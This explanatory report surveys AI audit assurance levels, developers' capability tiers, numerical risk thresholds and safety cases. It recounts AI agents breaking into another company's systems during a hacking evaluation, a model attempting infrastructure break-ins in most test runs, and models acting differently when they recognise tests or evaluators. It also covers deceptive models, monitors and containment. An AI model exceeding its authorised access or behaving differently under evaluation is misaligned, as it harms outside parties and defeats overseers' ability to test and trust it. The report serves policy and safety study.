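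Higher assurance levels did not always prevent security flaws. In 2017 researchers found that security chips from the manufacturer Infineon, including some certified at EAL5 or above, generated encryption keys that an attacker could break. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

By then, the countries that recognise each other's certificates had already lowered the general limit on mutual recognition from EAL4 to EAL2. Their 2014 agreement still allowed recognition at higher levels for products tested against shared requirements for their type. The American scheme replaced EALs with such requirements. High levels remain common for smart cards, a narrow type of product whose makers and evaluators have long experience of attacks on it.

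For AI assurance levels (AALs), a deep examination is most useful when people have agreed what to look for. Auditors of frontier developers can't yet rely on such an agreement.

### What the levels leave undecided

An AAL does not set a tolerable level of risk. Suppose a developer's policy allows it to release a model that gives useful help with 10% of requests for cyberattacks. AAL-4 auditors could establish almost beyond doubt that the developer follows this policy, without showing that 10% is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should also judge companies against laws and the industry's best practices, and that setting standards is a separate job from auditing. They admit that existing laws contain few substantive standards, and mention proposals for governments to set a risk limit and let private bodies find ways to meet it. US Representative Jay Obernolte's bill,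 the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

The proposal also does not settle which developers need which level. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These could be, for example, companies that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best at the time. A developer that was always four months behind would then need only AAL-1, even if its latest model could do more harm than any that existed a year earlier. Under IEC 61508, by contrast, the level depends on the hazard, regardless of how a developer compares with its competitors.

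Watching the leading developers most closely makes some sense, because people understand the newest capabilities least. Brundage and colleagues consider it too early to be more precise. They would leave later decisions to further research and new institutions, including an oversight body modelled on the one that inspects auditors of American public companies.

The science also limits what deeper access can reveal, because engineers can't read a network's weaknesses from its weights. The plan for AAL-3 includes "comprehensive interpretability research", meaning attempts to work out how a model reaches its answers, but this research may fail even with access to the weights. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques would remain at AAL-3. They propose funding research and starting pilot audits early, though much of the research they list is about proving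 what a company ran rather than predicting what a model will do.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises similar doubts. So does Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Krywko also reports an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the asker appeared to work at an AI lab. This could distort an audit at any assurance level, as could models' recognition of tests.

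In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) contrasts AI systems with AI-written mathematical proofs, which other people can check independently. He argues that the ability to check AI systems is not growing as fast as their capabilities, and calls for public, standardised testing tools.

An audit may therefore justify high confidence that a company hid no large training run, but much less confidence that its model is safe. A single AAL for the whole report would hide that difference, so it would be better to give each conclusion its own level.

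### Audits and laws since the proposal

The earliest examples predate the proposal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models would sabotage work, and saw an unredacted version of a related safety document so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released.

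Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI alongside the proposal in January 2026. His *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as an action-oriented think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the industry's auditor. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already said that developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

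Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and decide whether it has substantially complied with the law, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

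Cooley's account of the Illinois law mentions no assurance levels. It says auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these barely exist for frontier AI. An opinion column in CPA Practice Advisor, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), argues that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the audit covers the developer's compliance with the act. The act's duties are broad, ranging from publishing a safety framework to reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

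Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois law 0.2% of its revenue. The penalties are also modest, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, about the price of that audit, and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Adoption remains uneven among the leading companies. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit, and said it was unclear who inside the company could halt a release without executive leadership.

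The forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 probably failed, at least as a description of normal practice. It depended on standard methods and better ways to protect trade secrets. Krywko reported in September that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. In the same month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* said that outside evaluations had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which is closer to AAL-1. No audit labelled AAL-2 seems to have been published by then. However, a company could have privately allowed the depth of access AAL-2 requires, and the forecast was about when such audits would be possible, not when they would be common.

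Outside evaluators may now also gain deeper access by working inside frontier companies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. GovAI reports that chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting such embedded assessments. It recommends that the assessments start now, run continuously, and produce detailed public reports at least quarterly. It also recommends that they cover, at a minimum, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models.

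This would be more continuous than an AAL-2 audit, and resembles the way American regulators station inspectors at nuclear power plants. But the evaluators may not stay independent. Chiodo told Krywko that people who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Anthropic would also keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, though it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One safeguard would be to let evaluators say publicly whether each redaction was justified, as METR did in its review.

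## Capability tiers and numerical risk limits for frontier AI

Most leading AI developers build their safety rules around capability tiers. A tier describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for that ability and, if it finds the ability or can't rule it out, has to strengthen its safeguards and gather more evidence that they work. An auditor can check whether the developer follows these rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine developers with such capability thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

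### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. These range from level 1, where students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench, to level 4, where staff work with viruses such as Ebola in sealed rooms. A laboratory usually knows which organism it has and can look up the level, but an AI developer has to run experiments to find out what its model can do.

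| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None in particular |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is little more useful to an attacker than a search engine | Training to refuse harmful requests, and protection of the weights against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | Substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can do some tasks autonomously | Defences that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and protection against most criminal groups |

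Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels for later, when it would know more about the models that might need them.

In 2024 Anthropic separated capability thresholds, which described a model's abilities, from AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became standards for the safeguards that a threshold triggered. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for higher-risk abilities, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or doing AI research autonomously. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels".

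Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule it out. It added classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with such weapons, and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights, so that stealing them would take longer.

Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy in February, after more than two years' experience with the scheme. It relies less on ASLs and more on written assessments that outsiders can criticise. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, deals with ASLs in an appendix of notes. Its main chapters cover recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", governance, and Risk Reports, with rules on when the company must write them, what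 it may redact and how outsiders review them.

### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI uses two capability ratings, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

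The two ratings also differ in when the safeguards must be ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. This is reasonable for hacking ability, because a model that can break into networks is already a danger inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

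In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

### Astra, from test to consequence

OpenAI reached the Critical rating in two steps. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It began to monitor Astra's written reasoning and actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training, and paused any internal activity that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

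The need for safeguards during development was already clear from another incident, in which agents running on other OpenAI models compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and did not restart one large run until 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

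By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known flaws. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

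The rating required OpenAI to guard against people misusing the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added classifiers and investigated suspicious accounts. It also trained the model to respect restrictions and installed monitors that can stop a task if the model takes unauthorised actions. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI then judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

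Britain's AISI provided an outside check. Its researchers had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
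| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs support, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April a model completed an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company for the first time.

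AISI considers the results consistent with the Critical rating, but OpenAI did not base the rating on them. It had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch in November, about two weeks before AISI published. The test mostly bears on the second condition, that the model can attack a well-protected target when given a general goal. A test on one simulated network can't show that the model could find flaws in many real critical systems.

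The conditions also favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, according to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That was the right choice for assigning a tier, because a tier is meant to describe what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Whether the public version is safe enough depends on how often those safeguards fail, which Zero Energy did not test.

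### Where tiers differ from integrity levels

A SIL comes with a permitted failure rate, whereas under a Critical rating OpenAI's engineers must minimise the risk sufficiently, with no numerical target. Capability tiers resemble the severity scale that carmakers use at the start of a hazard analysis, because they describe how severe the harm could be but don't specify how often the protection may fail.

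OpenAI did publish one measurement, the rate at which its models refused jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's training. Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold improvement. If engineers treated each jailbreak as a demand, Astra's refusals would have a PFD of 0.085, within the SIL 1 band. But OpenAI did not announce a required refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra had to meet one or, if it did, by what margin it passed.

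The figure also covers only the model's refusals, which OpenAI backs up with classifiers and then investigators. If the classifiers stopped nine in ten of the requests that the model failed to refuse, 0.85% of all the requests would get through both layers. A LOPA for a chemical plant would require a figure like this for every layer. OpenAI's September announcement describes the layers but doesn't assign any of them a share of a target.

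Even a complete set of percentages would need interpretation, because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tiers have an advantage over integrity levels for general-purpose models because a developer can assign them without knowing what customers will build. A model that can break into a hardened network needs strong safeguards whether its customers write games or run hospitals. Tiers also let developers avoid estimating probabilities they can't support. METR notes that most of the policies it compared don't rely heavily even on numerical benchmarks to judge abilities, though xAI's and Magic's do.

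### Risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes stating directly how much risk is too much. For example, a threshold might limit how much an AI system may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is only a proxy for such a limit. It rests on the assumption that a model with a certain ability creates too much risk, which may stop being true if defences improve or attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

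"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to evaluate reliably, and recommends using both. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, set its capability thresholds accordingly, and rely mainly on those in day-to-day decisions. If risk estimates improve, the risk thresholds could be used more directly. Ideally, the paper argues, regulators would eventually set the limits, since they have more legitimacy than companies to decide what risk the public should bear. IEC's definition of tolerable risk likewise refers to the values of society, not those of the manufacturer.

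The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long combined limits in a similar way. Under its 1986 safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of dying in an accident. Engineers can't easily design a pump to that standard, so the commission also uses a more practical benchmark, which is that serious damage to the reactor core should occur no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation.

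To check a risk threshold, a developer needs an estimate of the risk. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) applies this method to AI systems. Assessors search systematically for ways a system could cause harm, follow each one from its source to its effects on society, and place its likelihood and severity in bands. They must also record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate so others can challenge them.

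Barrett and colleagues (2025) built nine such models for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Put simply, each model calculates

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per successful attack.

They had experts, and language models imitating experts, estimate how a model's benchmark scores would change each factor, then ran simulations to combine the uncertainties. This equation also helps interpret the Zero Energy result. AISI measured something close to the third factor, for one type of undefended target. At $168 a run, cost would deter few attackers, which affects the first two factors. But the test can't measure how many people would try, how many would get past the safeguards, or how much damage they would do.

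### From tolerable deaths to a safeguard's failure rate

Righetti (2025) made a simpler estimate for biological weapons in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In his main scenario, AI enables some people with an undergraduate science education to make a virus as complex as influenza. He estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding an average of about 12,000 deaths a year. Because the increase is only 0.85 percentage points, that average implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so most years would have no deaths and a few would be disastrous.

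Suppose a regulator decided to tolerate 120 additional expected deaths a year from this cause. The safeguards would have to reduce the added risk by a factor of

12,000 ÷ 120 = 100,

so they could fail to stop at most 1 in 100 of the attacks that the model would otherwise make possible. This is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, an ordinary requirement for a valve.

The uncertainty is much larger than for the valve. If Righetti's estimate of deaths were ten times too low, the safeguards would have to fail no more than once in 1,000 attacks. If it were ten times too high, one failure in ten attacks would be acceptable. The choice of 120 affects the required failure rate just as much, and no experiment can determine what that number should be.

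An attack can also take many requests. Someone making a virus might need 50 separate answers from the model. If a filter blocked 90% of dangerous requests at random, an attacker would be unlikely to get all 50. But if one jailbreak unlocks every answer, a filter that blocks 99% of test requests could stop fewer than 99% of attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) therefore measures how much effort testers need to get past the safeguards, then uses a separate model to estimate how many attackers would give up at that level of effort.

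In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 biology and security experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in a given year. The median rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models well and DNA manufacturers had to screen their orders. Together, these two safeguards would cut the added risk from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1, a factor of about 12. If the same factor applied to Righetti's scenario, about 1,000 additional expected deaths a year would remain, well above the regulator's limit of 120. This comparison is rough because the two studies define the epidemic differently, but it suggests that AI companies would struggle to meet such a limit without other layers, such as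 DNA screening.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to decide in advance what risk they will accept, but lets them set the level. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

A signatory must define measurable tiers for each of four risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation). The tiers must describe what models can do, and may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory must also explain why its use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its assessments and safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not go ahead, and must restrict or withdraw the model or improve its safeguards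 and assess it again. The code accepts both qualitative and numerical risk estimates.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public response to the code and to a similar California law. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for all the named risks except manipulation, for which its methods are still at an early stage. But its procedure for accepting risk sets no maximum probability. Instead, the company reviews the tiers and the safeguards and makes "a holistic judgment". Part of its safety margin comes from treating a model as having crossed a threshold whenever OpenAI can't rule that out, as it did with Astra in August.

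The framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the description of the highest is almost identical to the definition of Critical. Astra meets that definition, so it seems to have reached the top of the scale. The code requires a tier above the model, and OpenAI has none unless it has since added a fourth. Capability tiers can run out because they cover only the abilities their writers imagined. SILs avoid this problem because they are based on failure rates, which can always be set ten times lower.

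### Objections to the numbers

Critics of numerical limits argue that there is no accident record to support them. Failure rates for aircraft and plant relays can be estimated from decades of flights and thousands of replacements, but there is no comparable record of epidemics caused with the help of AI. Where developers have found serious incidents, as Anthropic did in its models' security tests, there have been too few to estimate rates under different conditions.

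Experts can fill the gap with estimates, but these vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the difference. Most experts in the 2025 biology survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the results came out.

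A numerical risk estimate can also look more certain than it is. A company that calculated a risk of 0.9 in a million against a limit of 1 in a million might release its model, even though the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100. The company would have an incentive to choose favourable assumptions. Critics of software failure rates raise a similar objection to SILs.

Supporters reply that a company can't avoid these judgements by leaving out the numbers. When OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", it accepted some remaining probability of severe harm. Readers can't tell whether that probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Two members of the Safety Advisory Group might also agree on the wording while having very different probabilities in mind, which they would at least discover if they had to give numbers.

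The history of nuclear power gives some support to both sides. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the risk of accidents far worse than any American reactor had experienced. A review committee concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and operator errors caused the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk while regulators were concentrating on the rupture of large pipes. So the analysis was most useful for showing which kinds of failure to examine, even though its overall probabilities were unreliable.

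AI developers have less data than the nuclear analysts, who had failure data for pumps and valves. For now, a risk model for AI is better suited to comparing safeguards, or finding the assumption that most affects the result, than to deciding whether an AI system narrowly meets a risk limit. Koessler and colleagues similarly advise setting risk thresholds now but making most decisions with capability thresholds.

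### Safety cases at the developers

A developer can also state its reasoning in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that UL 4600 requires for driverless cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case, which covers one system, from a framework such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which is a company-wide policy. A safety case can explain how the company applied the vaguer parts of its framework, such as "sufficiently minimized". Google DeepMind requires a governance body to approve a safety case before general deployment of a model that reaches one of the company's thresholds, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies.

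On 28 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has analysed before, and it doubted that such cases could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

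By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually look for ways out of the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

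Safety engineers would recognise the 35 seconds as a response time, like the one second allowed for the rotating blade in IEC's guide. An agent that carries out 300 commands a minute could complete 175 in 35 seconds, so OpenAI's safety case would need to show that those commands can't do serious harm. It would also need a failure rate for the halt system, which OpenAI could measure fairly easily by issuing several thousand test orders and counting the failures.

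The argument about the model itself is harder to complete. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies established methods of safety assurance to two hazards: a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. A developer can assess the weapons hazard by measuring what the model knows and how much effort is needed to bypass the safeguards. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model is not deceptive, because a deceptive model may recognise the test. The developer would need other evidence, such as the model's internal activity, or would have to argue that the containment holds even if the model is deceptive.
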